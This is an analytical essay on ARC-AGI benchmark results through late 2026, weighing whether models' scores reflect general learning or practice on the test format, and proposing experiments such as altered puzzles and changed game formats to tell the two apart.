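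ARC Prize's cost rules are out of date. Its testing policy limits a run on the semi-private games to $10,000, and the leaderboard is supposed to show only systems below that amount, according to its notes. All 12 of Astra's runs cost more, the cheapest by over $7,000.

The adapter also makes the test harder to audit. ARC Prize publishes replays of a model's moves, and with the Standard harness it can also read everything the model carries forward. With the adapter, some of that information is in a form only the provider can read. ARC Prize doesn't turn on any tools by default, but it acknowledged in April that a model might be using tools of its own behind the interface, where outsiders can't see them.

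## Could training for the format explain the scores?

A replay shows what a model did during a game, but not what it had practised beforehand. The crudest way to spoil a test is contamination, the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data. Keeping the tasks secret prevents most contamination, but not what ARC Prize calls domain-specific overfitting, in which a developer trains a model on many tasks that resemble the test's. This raises the model's score without improving its abilities elsewhere, and the developer never has to see a hidden task.

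ARC Prize has changed its test twice, and each change was a rough check on whether training for the format explained the scores. A model that had become better at learning should also do well on the new test, but one that had only been trained on the old format should do badly.

### What happened when the tests changed

In December 2024, the preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on ARC-AGI-1, which exceeded the test's nominal human level. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the test used 100 semi-private puzzles. OpenAI had trained this version on about three quarters of the public training puzzles. The rules allowed this, because Chollet published those puzzles for training, but it meant that the model's training had already covered the format.

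The o3 model that OpenAI released the following April scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2. Comparing this with the preview's 88% on ARC-AGI-1 exaggerates the effect of the new test, because the released model was different and smaller. It scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 at medium reasoning effort, so its own drop was from 53% to about 3%, which is still large.

Scores recovered within a year. ARC Prize (2025) reported in December that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 led the verified commercial models on ARC-AGI-2 with 37.6%. GPT-5.2 came close to the average person's result soon afterwards, and in February 2026 Google announced a score of 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. After ARC Prize launched the games, *ARC-AGI-3* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40% on them and that the best model, Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

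Some newer models show the same pattern. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 19 entries from July to November 2026 with scores on all three tests, including these seven.

| Model | Maker | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 16 July | 87.2% | 52.6% | 0.32% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 24 July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
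| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 21 September | 90.2% | 61.4% | 10.05% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 28 September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Mercury 3 Preview | Inception | 19 October | 88.5% | 61.8% | 0.17% |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |

Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small score almost the same on both grid tests, but Sonnet's score on the games is 28 times Inkling's. The list doesn't name the harness used for each score, so Sonnet may have had help with its memory that Inkling lacked. Such help would probably explain only part of the gap, since the Provider Adapter multiplied Astra's score by less than six even at the effort setting where it helped most. A high score on the grid puzzles is evidently a poor predictor of a model's score on the games.

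The drop in scores on the games doesn't show that practice produced the high grid scores. The games require exploration and a long memory, which the grid puzzles don't, so a model that had really learned to solve the grids could still fail the games. ARC Prize also picks tasks that current models fail, so scores were almost certain to drop at the launch.

Each new test was harder for people too. They need about ten times as long for a puzzle from ARC-AGI-2 as for one from ARC-AGI-1, and the average tester's estimated score on the public games is below 50%. But people's average scores changed by tens of points at most, while the models' scores fell nearly to zero, so greater difficulty explains only part of the models' drop. The rest could be due to the choice of tasks, practice with the old format, or both, and we can't tell these causes apart using the scores alone.

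### How practice can cover a whole format

Every ARC-AGI-1 puzzle has its own rule, which prevented models from scoring well if they could only repeat patterns close to their training data. Reasoning models can solve puzzles that differ somewhat more from their training data, so a developer no longer needs training puzzles that match the hidden ones exactly, only enough of them that each hidden puzzle is similar to at least one.

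*ARC-AGI-3* outlines how a developer could produce them. With some details added for illustration, the procedure for grid puzzles would run as follows.

1. A model invents new puzzles in the style of ARC. In one of them, for instance, every blue shape turns into its mirror image and any hole in it fills with yellow. If the model writes this rule as a short program, the program can produce both the example grids and the correct answer.
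2. A model tries to solve each puzzle many times and writes out its reasoning.
3. Ordinary software compares each answer with the correct one, cell by cell, and discards the failures.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, then starts again with harder puzzles.

A model can learn this way even if it starts out bad at the puzzles. If it solves a puzzle in only 5% of its attempts, 20 independent attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success, which the developer can then use to train the model. The method needs a program that can check answers without a person marking them, so a developer couldn't use it for marriage advice, for example.

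ARC Prize says such a loop can scale to millions of tasks. Suppose every rule in a test were a sequence of three steps, each chosen from 50 possible steps. There would be 125,000 rules, and a million random puzzles would cover each about eight times. The arrangement of shapes and colours in a hidden puzzle would still be new to the model, but the model would have trained on the puzzle's rule. Coverage would be less complete for real puzzles, because they don't reduce to a fixed list of steps.

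ARC Prize believes something like this happened with its first two tests, "either incidentally or intentionally". It could happen incidentally if a company trained a model on a large collection of logic puzzles that included grids like ARC's.

The procedure would work for the games as well, because software can tell whether a player has completed a level and count the moves. Speed isn't a great obstacle, since ARC Prize wrote its own game engine in Python and set a minimum of 1,000 frames per second. Variety may be harder to achieve. ARC Prize's game designers often had more trouble thinking of new games than programming them, and a model that invents a million games may base them on only a few hundred ideas.

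Whether such training counts as overfitting depends on what else it improves. Someone who has played hundreds of different board games will probably pick up the next one quickly, and few people would call that cheating. If practice on a million invented games also helped a model learn unfamiliar software or laboratory equipment faster, the model would have become a better learner. ARC Prize objects to training that raises the score "without improving performance on any other domain". Researchers can tell which has happened only by testing the model on other tasks.

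ARC Prize also argues, more broadly, that reasoning models can automate work in any field where they have enough knowledge and receive exact feedback on their answers, but are still limited elsewhere. It says that people can reason without being bound by their knowledge of a field. This exaggerates the contrast, since a good lawyer may reason badly about a broken engine. The claim about models is more plausible. If it is right, their scores will rise on any new test with automatic marking once developers have had time to practise for it.

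### What the colour code proves

ARC Prize's direct evidence that models have learned its format comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Language models receive ARC puzzles as grids of digits. When ARC Prize displays the puzzles to people, it replaces each digit with a colour that can't be inferred from the digit itself. The prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or any colours, yet Gemini's reasoning included the correct pairs "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)".

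Gemini is very unlikely to have guessed the colours by luck. Someone picking two different colours at random from ARC's ten would get both right once in 90 tries, and a model that knew nothing about ARC would have no reason to turn digits into colours. Gemini must have seen the colour code in training and recognized the format from the grids.

This doesn't show that Google deliberately trained the model to do well on ARC. The puzzles have been public since 2019, and people have written many programs and papers about them, so a model trained on much of the internet would probably learn the code anyway. It also doesn't show that any hidden puzzle leaked. ARC Prize's reference for the passage leads to a collection of runs on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, some of which Gemini may have seen before.

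The passage also doesn't show how much Gemini's score benefited, because a solver who knows that 3 is green still has to work out what happens to green shapes. ARC Prize reasonably concludes that ARC data is "well represented" in the model, but the passage can't show whether Gemini was trained on millions of similar puzzles or only on text about the test.

### Small systems built for the puzzles

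Researchers can also learn what the tests demand by building a system that can do nothing else. One example is the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, published in 2025. TRM is a neural network with seven million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Large language models have billions.

TRM starts with a rough answer grid and revises it over several rounds. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained it on ARC puzzles and on altered copies of them, with colours swapped or grids rotated. It has no language ability or knowledge of the world, but it scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. The released o3, which could write essays and computer programs, scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, although on a different set of puzzles.

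CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is smaller still, with about 76,000 parameters, and is not trained before the test. It starts afresh on each puzzle and searches for a compact description that reproduces the grids it is given. The idea is that the shortest description will usually contain the rule, because stating a rule once takes less space than listing every cell. CompressARC solved about 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles.

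CompressARC can't have overfitted to lookalike puzzles, since it never sees any. Its designers instead built knowledge of the format into the network, for example by making it treat all colours alike at the start. Under Chollet's theory, this counts as prior knowledge. Even so, the system learns each rule from only a few grids. This is very efficient learning within a very narrow field, and it is close to what Chollet wanted to measure.

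The NVARC team at Nvidia came closest to the procedure described above. It won the 2025 ARC Prize competition on ARC-AGI-2, against more than 1,400 other teams, with a score of 24%. The team trained a four-billion-parameter model on artificially generated puzzles. It also used test-time training, in which a system trains briefly on each puzzle's examples before answering. The same technique produced the best result of the 2024 competition, 53.5% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. The 2020 winner reached about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations.

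StochasticGoose, a small network by Dries Smit of Tufa Labs, also won the 2025 preview competition for the games by learning which actions change the picture. It completed 18 levels on three hidden games and scored 12.58%, according to ARC Prize. The entries that used language models completed at most five levels. But StochasticGoose took 255,964 actions in total, and ARC Prize concluded that some of the preview games were too easy to beat by brute force. ARC Prize then changed its game designs, so the 12.58% isn't comparable with scores on the full test.

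Liew claims that such weaknesses remain and that a player can beat all 25 public games without intelligent exploration, ten of them with a single blind action. The single-action claim is hard to believe as stated. Every public game has at least six levels, which a player must complete in order, so one move can't legitimately finish a game. Liew may be counting less than a whole game. Liew also reports a software fault that lets a player bypass 18 of the games. The paper is also unreliable about its own results, describing a score of 0.30 as the result on all 55 private games in one place and as a public leaderboard score in another.

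The small systems show that a moderately high score on the grid tests doesn't require general ability, but they leave open whether a very high score does. TRM's 45% on ARC-AGI-1 is well below the average person's score, and none of these systems has come near the 90% or more that the best general-purpose models now reach on ARC-AGI-2. A much larger system with the same narrow training might reach scores that high.

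### ARC-AGI-3 scores since the launch

Only some of the published scores on the games were measured under the same conditions. The table below shows the highest scores from the official setup without the Provider Adapter.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on the semi-private games |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
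| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

ARC Prize has since listed higher scores, including 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October and 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 on 17 November. These probably don't belong in this table, because they may have been achieved with the Provider Adapter. The same list gives GPT-6 a score of 99.95%, which matches Astra's result with the adapter rather than its 62.7%. Astra's 62.7% is therefore the latest score safely comparable with those from March.

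On this comparison, the best score rose about 125-fold in less than six months. The jump in July needs some caution because it took 15 days but is between models from two companies, each of which had been training its own for months. The Decoder also reported a complaint that the official setup may have favored Anthropic's models over OpenAI's. The rise is just as clear within each company, from 0.20% for GPT 5.4 to 62.7% for Astra at OpenAI, and from 0.50% to 30.16% at Anthropic.

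Scores would rise rapidly after publication if developers had started training models for the games, but also if general-purpose models were improving quickly and had just become able to work out a game's rules. Models tend either to understand a game or to fail at it completely, so a modest improvement in understanding could raise the score a great deal.

Three models from Elon Musk's company xAI are a more suggestive case. Between July and September, their scores on the games rose from 0.32% to 2.11% and then to 10.05%. On ARC-AGI-2, they scored 52.6%, 67.1% and 61.4%. The last model did worse than the second on ARC-AGI-2 and almost five times as well on the games, as one might expect if xAI had shifted its effort to the games. But ARC Prize began using the Provider Adapter in September, and a change of harness alone could have raised the last model's score on the games.

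### Reasons to think the progress is general

Because the hidden games mostly use different mechanics, developers can't prepare for them simply by copying the public ones. According to ARC Prize, the developer who placed third in the first round of the 2026 competition found that results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard results, which suggests that the difference is real. But developers can still build imitations from the published design rules, which allow far more variety than the 25 public games do.

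Knowing the public games in advance greatly raises scores on those games. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes an agent based on GPT-5.6 that won all 183 public levels and wrote manuals for other models. With these manuals, Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, scored 96.42. The manuals gave it most of the information that players are meant to discover for themselves. ARC Prize calls this task-specific overfitting and keeps public-set scores off its official leaderboard for that reason.

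The top three entries in the competition's first round all used open general-purpose models of about 30 billion parameters. Tufa Labs, which won, reported that its gains came from better underlying models and from using images, and that hand-crafted tools made the model worse. If narrow preparation were the easiest way to score well on the hidden games, the winners would probably have used it more, since they were free to prepare as much as they liked. But they may have had too little time or money to try it on a large scale.

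Exposure to ARC material alone also doesn't seem to explain the reasoning models' success. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that the newest base models, which answer without reasoning step by step, still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. Those models had almost certainly seen the public puzzles. Training on lookalike puzzles could explain the difference, because it would normally happen in the later stage of training that turns a base model into a reasoning model.

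General-purpose models had overtaken the specialists on ARC-AGI-2 by the end of 2025. Opus 4.5 scored 37.6%, compared with 24% for NVARC's winning entry, though Opus cost $2.20 per puzzle instead of $0.20 and was tested on a different hidden set. Anthropic may have trained Opus on grid puzzles too. But Opus could also do many other things, so its higher score did not require a narrow system.

The same companies' models improved in many other fields at the same time. The software developer Simon Willison noted that GPT-6 Astra appears to beat Anthropic's Fable on most of the benchmarks OpenAI reported. On two computer-security tests, Astra outscored GPT-5.6 Sol by 100% to 78.5% (ExploitBench) and 42.4% to 30.3% (ExploitGym). According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the next version gained 6.2 percentage points on an internal OpenAI test of longer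 assignments in consulting, finance and design. Practice on puzzle games alone would not be expected to produce any of these gains.

These gains weaken the idea that Astra's progress was confined to ARC-AGI-3, but they can't show that one general ability produced all of them. A company with enough money could also make such gains by training a model separately for games, security and office work. According to IBTimes UK, for example, OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 to follow the templates professionals supply for slides and spreadsheets. The figures also come from OpenAI, which chose the tests.

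Scores on the first two tests probably reflect both practice with the format and some real ability to handle new problems. ARC Prize suspects overfitting, but still credits reasoning models with some of that ability. Practice could easily have raised the later scores, because the grid formats had been public for years and were easy to imitate, and small specialised systems could solve some of the tasks. How much practice contributed to any particular model's score is unknown.

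### What is known about Astra's training

ARC Prize's report on Astra covers the model's scores, costs and strategies but doesn't say whether OpenAI trained it on the public games or on imitations of them. ARC Prize controls the harness and can keep special preparation out of it, but it can't inspect the training data of a model it reaches through a company's interface. It promises to discount direct preparation only "to the extent possible".

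OpenAI was working with the public games by July 2026, when it used them to study the official harness. This shows that OpenAI was interested in the test but doesn't establish that Astra was trained on it.

Astra's behaviour doesn't settle the question either. ARC Prize was struck by the compact notation Astra used to record the rules of a game, the positions of objects and its next moves. In one game, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for two steps of a plan to extend and retract parts of a mechanism. Astra may have invented this shorthand because it suited the problem, but a model that had practised on thousands of puzzle games could well also have developed such habits during training.

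Astra's score of 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none is also hard to interpret. ARC Prize theorizes that dense practice reduces the need to adapt during the test, so such practice might produce a high score with little reasoning. But a very capable model might also need little reasoning, or might reason in its visible replies.

### How to find out

OpenAI could answer part of the question by publishing what kinds of games Astra trained on, preferably after an outside auditor had checked the data. It would be more informative if researchers trained two otherwise identical models, one with all ARC-like games removed from its training data, and compared their scores on the hidden games. That would be very expensive with models of Astra's size.

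A university could run a cheaper version with an open model that does badly on the games. It would train the model on many invented games, then test it on the hidden games and on unrelated tasks. If the model's score on the hidden games rose from 3% to 60% and nothing else improved, the experiment would show that practice with the format can produce a score like Astra's, but not that OpenAI had used this method.

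Outsiders can test Astra itself by changing the format of a game while keeping its hidden rules. Designers would make a set of new games, each in two versions. One version would use the familiar coloured grid and seven actions, and the other would present the same rules in a very different form, such as written messages about a network of rooms and machines. Different first-time players would try each version to give it its own human baseline. The models would play both versions, with no memory of one while playing the other.

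A poor score on the unfamiliar version could also mean that the model had trouble reading it. The designers could check this by explaining the rules to the model in extra runs. Suppose it scored 95% on the grid version and 40% on the unfamiliar one without the explanation, but 95% on both with it. This would suggest that it could read and play both versions equally well, and was worse only at discovering the rules of the unfamiliar one. That would be strong evidence that practice with the format had raised its grid score. If it scored 95% on both without the explanation, practice with ARC's format could hardly explain its grid score.

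The text games of DiG-bench come fairly close to the unfamiliar version, and Astra won about half of them without extra tools. But they aren't translations of the ARC-AGI-3 games, so the result may reflect their difficulty more than Astra's training. A proper test would need matched pairs of games, and the designers would have to keep the new format secret until every model had played, because developers could train models on it once it was public.

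## Do models solve these puzzles the way people do?

Outsiders can look for evidence of how a model reaches its answers, even though they can't inspect most models' training. A model's method matters because a puzzle's examples always fit more than one rule. In the invented puzzle below, each digit stands for a colour and each dot for an empty cell.

```
Example in   Example out   Test in    Answer A   Answer B
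.22...       ......        .222..     ......     ......
......       ......        ......     ......     ......
.3333.       .3333.        ..33..     ..33..     ......
......       ......        ......     ......     ......
..44..       ......        .4444.     ......     .4444.
```

Most people would probably say that the top and bottom shapes disappear, which gives answer A. But those shapes are also the two smallest in the example, and removing the two smallest shapes from the test grid gives answer B. If the middle shape had been the largest in the test grid too, both rules would have given the same answer, and a correct answer wouldn't have shown which rule the solver used. A solver that uses a shortcut can therefore score well when the test grids resemble the examples but fail when they don't.

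### The rules behind correct answers

*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), by Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and her colleagues, sorts easy ARC-style puzzles by concept, such as "inside and outside" or "top and bottom", so that researchers can test whether a solver grasps a concept in many different settings. People did far better on these puzzles than the AI systems of the time. Later in 2023, Mitchell reported in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* that OpenAI's GPT-4 still fell well short of people, and that the version that could take images did substantially worse than the text-only one.

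By 2025, the best models had caught up with people in accuracy. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC's 480 test grids. Given the grids as digits and set to medium reasoning effort, o3 got 77.1% right, Gemini 66.0% and Claude 60.2%. The online workers in the 2023 study, who saw the puzzles as images, got 73%.

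The researchers also asked each model to state its rule in words, as people had been asked to do in the 2023 study. They then judged whether each rule was the one the puzzle's designers intended. The table covers only correct answers, from runs in which the models received the puzzles as text and could use Python.

| Rule stated with a correct answer | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | People |
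|---|---|---|---|---|
| The intended rule | 72.7% | 72.4% | 80.3% | 74.0% |
| An unintended rule that fits the examples | 20.9% | 19.7% | 9.5% | 3.2% |
| A rule that doesn't fit the examples | 6.3% | 7.9% | 9.1% | 4.1% |
| Unclear or missing | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 18.8% |

Beger and colleagues emphasize that about 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The human figure is less certain than it looks, because nearly a fifth of the people's rules were unclear or missing. If all of those people had used unintended or wrong rules, the human figure would be 26%, close to o3's. That is unlikely, since many of them probably didn't bother to explain themselves. Of the human rules the researchers could classify, 91% were the intended ones.

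Many of the models' shortcuts relied on the digits that stood for colours. In a ConceptARC puzzle much like the one above, Gemini sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by colour digit, and removed the first two, which was wrong. In another puzzle, whose answer was the colour in the middle, Claude found the rarest digits, put them in numerical order and chose the second, which happened to be correct. Someone looking at colours would have no reason to sort them this way, so the comparison with people isn't quite fair. People might take similar shortcuts if they saw only digits, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They reply that their point is about what a high score can prove, and I think they are right about that.

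Calculations from the published percentages also show how often o3's shortcuts, unintended rules that fit the examples, led to correct answers. When o3 stated the intended rule, its grid was correct in 264 of 275 cases (96%). When it stated a shortcut, its grid was correct in 76 of 137 cases (55%). A model that scored 97% on a similar test with shortcuts this unreliable could have used them on at most about 7% of the puzzles. Very high scores therefore leave less room for shortcuts than o3's score did, unless newer models have found more reliable ones.

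### Can stated rules be trusted?

A model may state one rule and use another, so the researchers compared each model's stated rule with the grid it produced. The two matched in more than 90% of cases, including cases where the grid was wrong. This rules out explanations that have nothing to do with the answer, but a model could still have found the answer in some other way during its hidden reasoning and then written a rule to fit.

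The models' rules also varied from run to run. When Beger and colleagues gave each model the same 48 test grids three times, the overall shares of intended and unintended rules hardly changed. But each model's rule fell into the same category all three times for only about 55% of the grids, so a model that states the intended rule once may use a shortcut on the same puzzle the next time. Classifying the rules took some judgement, and pairs of researchers agreed on about 85% of the rules they both rated.

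### Images instead of digits

The models did much worse when they received the puzzles as images. The accuracy of o3 fell from 77.1% to 5.6%, and recovered only to 29.2% when the model could use Python to analyse the picture. Gemini and Claude stayed below 7% even with Python.

When the puzzles were given as images, accuracy understated the models' ability. With Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the test grids but answered only 29.2% correctly. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often got the size of the grid wrong or put an object slightly out of place, and a single wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. So neither a low score on images nor a high score on text is strong evidence of whether a model can find the intended rule.

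### Newer models on new puzzles

Beger and colleagues didn't grade the rules of any later models. The closest follow-up is *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes some of the same researchers. They generated 1,600 new puzzles and tested eight open-weight models on them. They didn't ask the models for rules, but they gave each puzzle ten test grids, which makes it harder to succeed with a shortcut.

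The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, answered 63% of the grids correctly. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. If its rule for each puzzle had been either completely right or completely wrong, both figures would have been about 63%. If it had instead had an independent 63% chance of solving each grid, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of the puzzles. The actual results fall between these two cases, as one would expect if the model's rules were often partly right.

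Carelessness could produce a similar pattern. A solver who knew every rule but made a mistake on one grid in ten would get all ten of a puzzle's grids right only 35% of the time. The team tested only models, so it isn't clear how consistent people would be. The models in this study are also much weaker than Astra.

The same study gives some evidence that models form real abstractions. Mondorf and colleagues recorded the internal activity of Qwen3.5-27B after it had read each puzzle's examples. Puzzles that called for the same kind of change, such as moving or recolouring an object, produced more similar activity than puzzles that called for different changes. In these comparisons, the puzzle with the same change was the closer match 73.4% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The figure fell only to 71.6% when the team compared puzzles that looked alike, so similar appearance explains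 little of the result. But the researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown that the model uses this grouping to solve the puzzles.

They also trained a small, 18-million-parameter network on only the examples from these puzzles. With three examples per puzzle, it answered 17.6% of the test grids correctly. With 24, it answered 77.4% correctly, more than any of the large models scored with three. Extra examples rule out shortcuts that fit the first few by coincidence. A solver that prefers the intended rule from the start needs fewer examples, which is the kind of efficiency Chollet wanted to measure.

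### What Astra wrote down

For ARC-AGI-3, the evidence about method comes from notes that Astra wrote for its own use during play, several of which ARC Prize published. One note, from the game wa30, records the turn number, the player's coordinates, and that the player is carrying nothing and facing west. Another, from s5i5, a game with parts that extend and rotate, lists where on the screen to click for each operation. The shorthand plan quoted earlier is also from s5i5. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models but found Astra's more precise, describing them as "compact symbolic world models".

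These notes are better evidence of a model's method than a rule it states when asked, because Astra needs them in the Standard harness to carry its plans from one move to the next. They also contain what one would hope to find if Astra had understood the games.

However, ARC Prize chose the examples and hasn't reported how often the notes were accurate or how often Astra followed them. The notes also mainly show how Astra works in the Standard harness. With the Provider Adapter, it could rely on retained reasoning that ARC Prize can't read. The notes can't be compared with people's, because the human players had no scratch pad.

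Researchers could edit Astra's notes to test whether it depends on them. In s5i5, for example, they could swap the recorded positions of two controls before Astra's next turn. If Astra then clicked the wrong control, it must have been using the note. If it clicked the right one, it was getting the position from somewhere else, such as the picture.

### Is perception the obstacle?

A model that fails a game may have misread the screen, or it may have read it correctly but failed to work out the rules. *ARC-AGI-3* says that the main challenge is "intended to be reasoning, rather than perception", which is why nothing moves between turns. This is only a design goal, but it fits the earlier evidence that Opus 4.6 could read the screen of a game on which, without Duke's harness, it scored zero.

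In a November 2026 paper, Banwait argues that perception, not planning, determines how well models play. In one experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro played the first level of the game ls20 with the screen presented in four ways. The human baseline for that level is about ten actions.

| What the model received | Actions used |
|---|---|
| The screen as a grid of numbers | 200 to 300, without finishing |
| An image of the screen | 12 to 24 |
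| The image and a description of its structure | 12 |
| The image, the description and the ability to run code | 6 |

The effect is large, but it comes from a single trial on one easy level. On a harder level of the same game, Gemini ran out of actions when it had only screenshots, but finished in six actions when Banwait added a briefing on what the objects were and how they worked. This shows that Gemini could plan once it knew the rules, but the briefing gave away what the player is supposed to find out, so the result doesn't show that Gemini had been unable to see what was in the screenshots.

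The disagreement is partly about what counts as perception. Banwait blames most failures on "perceptual misinduction", defined as a wrong belief about what an object is or does. This covers mistaking a wall for a floor, which is an error of perception, but also not knowing that a switch opens a door, which isn't, because every player starts out not knowing it. By this definition, Banwait attributes 72% of the points that an agent lost on the public games to perception. But on the levels where it got stuck, the agent restated its goal a median of eight times, compared with once on the levels it completed. It seems to have had trouble working out what it was supposed to do, which is one of the abilities ARC Prize wants to test.

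Banwait's other results fit this reading. A conventional program recovered every cell of the screen correctly in 23 games that Banwait hadn't used to develop it, but it often failed to work out what the objects were for. It identified the player's piece in only 6 of 14 keyboard games, and only 7 of the 29 objects it took to be clickable responded to a click.

Two full runs on the public games are more informative than the trial on one level. The agent scored 59.4% without the program's briefing and 63.5% with it. If perception were the main obstacle, better perception should have helped much more. The agent's score on the hidden competition games rose from 10.98 to 16.53 when Banwait added the full perception program, but Banwait also changed the agent's memory.

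Images helped Gemini here but hurt every model on ConceptARC, and differences between the tasks could explain this. A ConceptARC answer has to reproduce every cell exactly, while a player in a game only has to choose the next move. An ARC-AGI-3 screen also contains 4,096 numbers, far more than most grid puzzles, which makes shapes harder to recognize in the text. Gemini 3.1 Pro is also newer than the models that Beger and colleagues tested. The way a game is presented can clearly make a great difference to some models, but both sides' evidence suggests that discovering what the objects do is harder. Astra scored 99.9% without any such briefing, so neither problem can have held it back much under those conditions.

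### Evidence from changed conditions

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, argue that researchers need to intervene in a model's reasoning instead of only observing it. A correct answer doesn't reveal the method, a convincing explanation may have little to do with how the model reached its answer, and efficient play doesn't show what the model learned. They propose changing the puzzle or the evidence and checking whether the model's behaviour changes in the right way.

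Some of these changes involve pairs of puzzles. In one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, coloured cells drop to the bottom of their columns. A second puzzle adds a grey background but keeps the rule, so a solver that understands the first should also solve the second. In a third, connected cells drop together as one object, so the solver has to change its approach. Both comparisons are needed because a solver that ignored every change would look robust in the first and fail the second.

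Other changes happen within a single game. In r11l, the player moves an object using two connected handles, one white and one dark grey. Suppose an agent believes it can move the white handle but the grey one is fixed. Researchers would make several copies of the game at that point and give the agent different evidence in each.

| New evidence | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| A click on the grey handle makes the handles swap roles | Stop believing that the grey handle is fixed |
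| A click on an empty cell moves the white handle there | Keep believing that the white handle moves |
| A click on an obstacle moves nothing | Keep both beliefs |
| None | Carry on as before |

An agent that just tried different clicks until something worked might also finish the level, but its beliefs wouldn't change in this pattern. Every copy must allow the same amount of computation, so that extra search isn't mistaken for learning.

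This test would add information to the ARC-AGI-3 score, which already penalizes blind search. A model that had practised on many similar games might guess the rules at once and score well without ever having to correct itself. Giving it evidence against its guess would show whether it can. Kim and Kim haven't yet tried the method on any model, and they acknowledge that even a perfect result wouldn't show what happens inside one.

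### Does general intelligence require human methods?

A model might pass all these tests by a method that no person uses. Whether that would count against it depends on the definition of general intelligence. ARC Prize's definition covers only which skills a system can learn and how efficiently it learns them, so an unusual method would not count against the model. Kim and Kim also warn against treating human-like efficiency as the standard for good reasoning.

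Beger and colleagues attach more importance to human concepts. They argue that AI systems need to grasp the abstractions people use in order to generalize, and to explain themselves, in ways people can understand. But they don't call unintended rules incorrect, and they accept that non-human reasoning can be useful, for example in finding new patterns in proteins.

The need for explanation is a good reason to want human-like systems, but it has little to do with intelligence. A good mathematician may be bad at explaining a proof. The argument about generalization is stronger, at least for the grid puzzles. In the invented puzzle, both rules fit the example, so logic alone doesn't make answer A better than answer B. Answer A is right because the designer and most other people find its rule more natural. A solver that finds different rules natural will keep giving answers that people mark wrong,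 no matter how well it reasons. To do as well as people on such puzzles, a system must share many of their preferences among rules, though it doesn't have to apply the rules the way people do.

This argument is weaker for the ARC-AGI-3 games, because players can test their theories as they play. A player who is wrong about what a switch does finds out when the door stays shut. Human-like expectations help a player guess correctly sooner, but any theory that correctly predicts what the game will do is good enough to win. High scores on ARC-AGI-3 are therefore weaker evidence of human-like thinking than high scores on the grid puzzles.

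Under ARC Prize's definition, a model's method still matters as evidence of how the model will perform in situations nobody has tested. A strange rule isn't a worrying shortcut if it gives the right answer in every variation of a task. o3's shortcuts were a problem because they failed almost half the time, not because they were strange.

### A test with altered puzzles

Beger and colleagues replaced each digit in the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 with a symbol, such as a question mark for 1. This leaves every rule unchanged. In two runs on ARC-AGI-1, GPT-5.2 scored 77.2% and 80.8% with digits but 63.2% and 67.1% with symbols. On ARC-AGI-2, it scored about 23% with digits and 15% with symbols.

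They conclude that training on ARC puzzles has made the model depend on the usual digits. This is plausible and fits the earlier evidence that Gemini 3 had learned ARC's colour code. But a grid of punctuation marks may be harder for a language model to read. Swapping the digits among themselves would avoid this problem, because the model would still see ordinary digits.

A fuller test would use four versions of each puzzle, with a fresh run of the model for each.

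1. The original puzzle.
2. The same puzzle with the digits swapped consistently in every grid. The intended rule still works, but a shortcut that sorts colours by number may not.
3. The original examples with a new test grid on which the intended rule and a likely shortcut give different answers, as in the puzzle at the start of this section.
4. A puzzle that looks similar but has a different rule, for instance that the leftmost and rightmost shapes disappear. This would catch a model that recognizes the puzzle and repeats a familiar solution.

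The wrong answers to the third version would be especially useful for detecting shortcuts. Suppose a model solved 95 of 100 original puzzles but only 60 with the new test grids. If 30 of its 40 wrong answers were exactly the grids the shortcuts predict, it was almost certainly using those shortcuts. If its errors followed no such pattern, the new grids might just be harder. People should take the test too, since a similar drop in their scores would also suggest that the new grids are harder. The researchers would have to write down the shortcuts before the test, and could take many of them from the rules Beger and colleagues have published.

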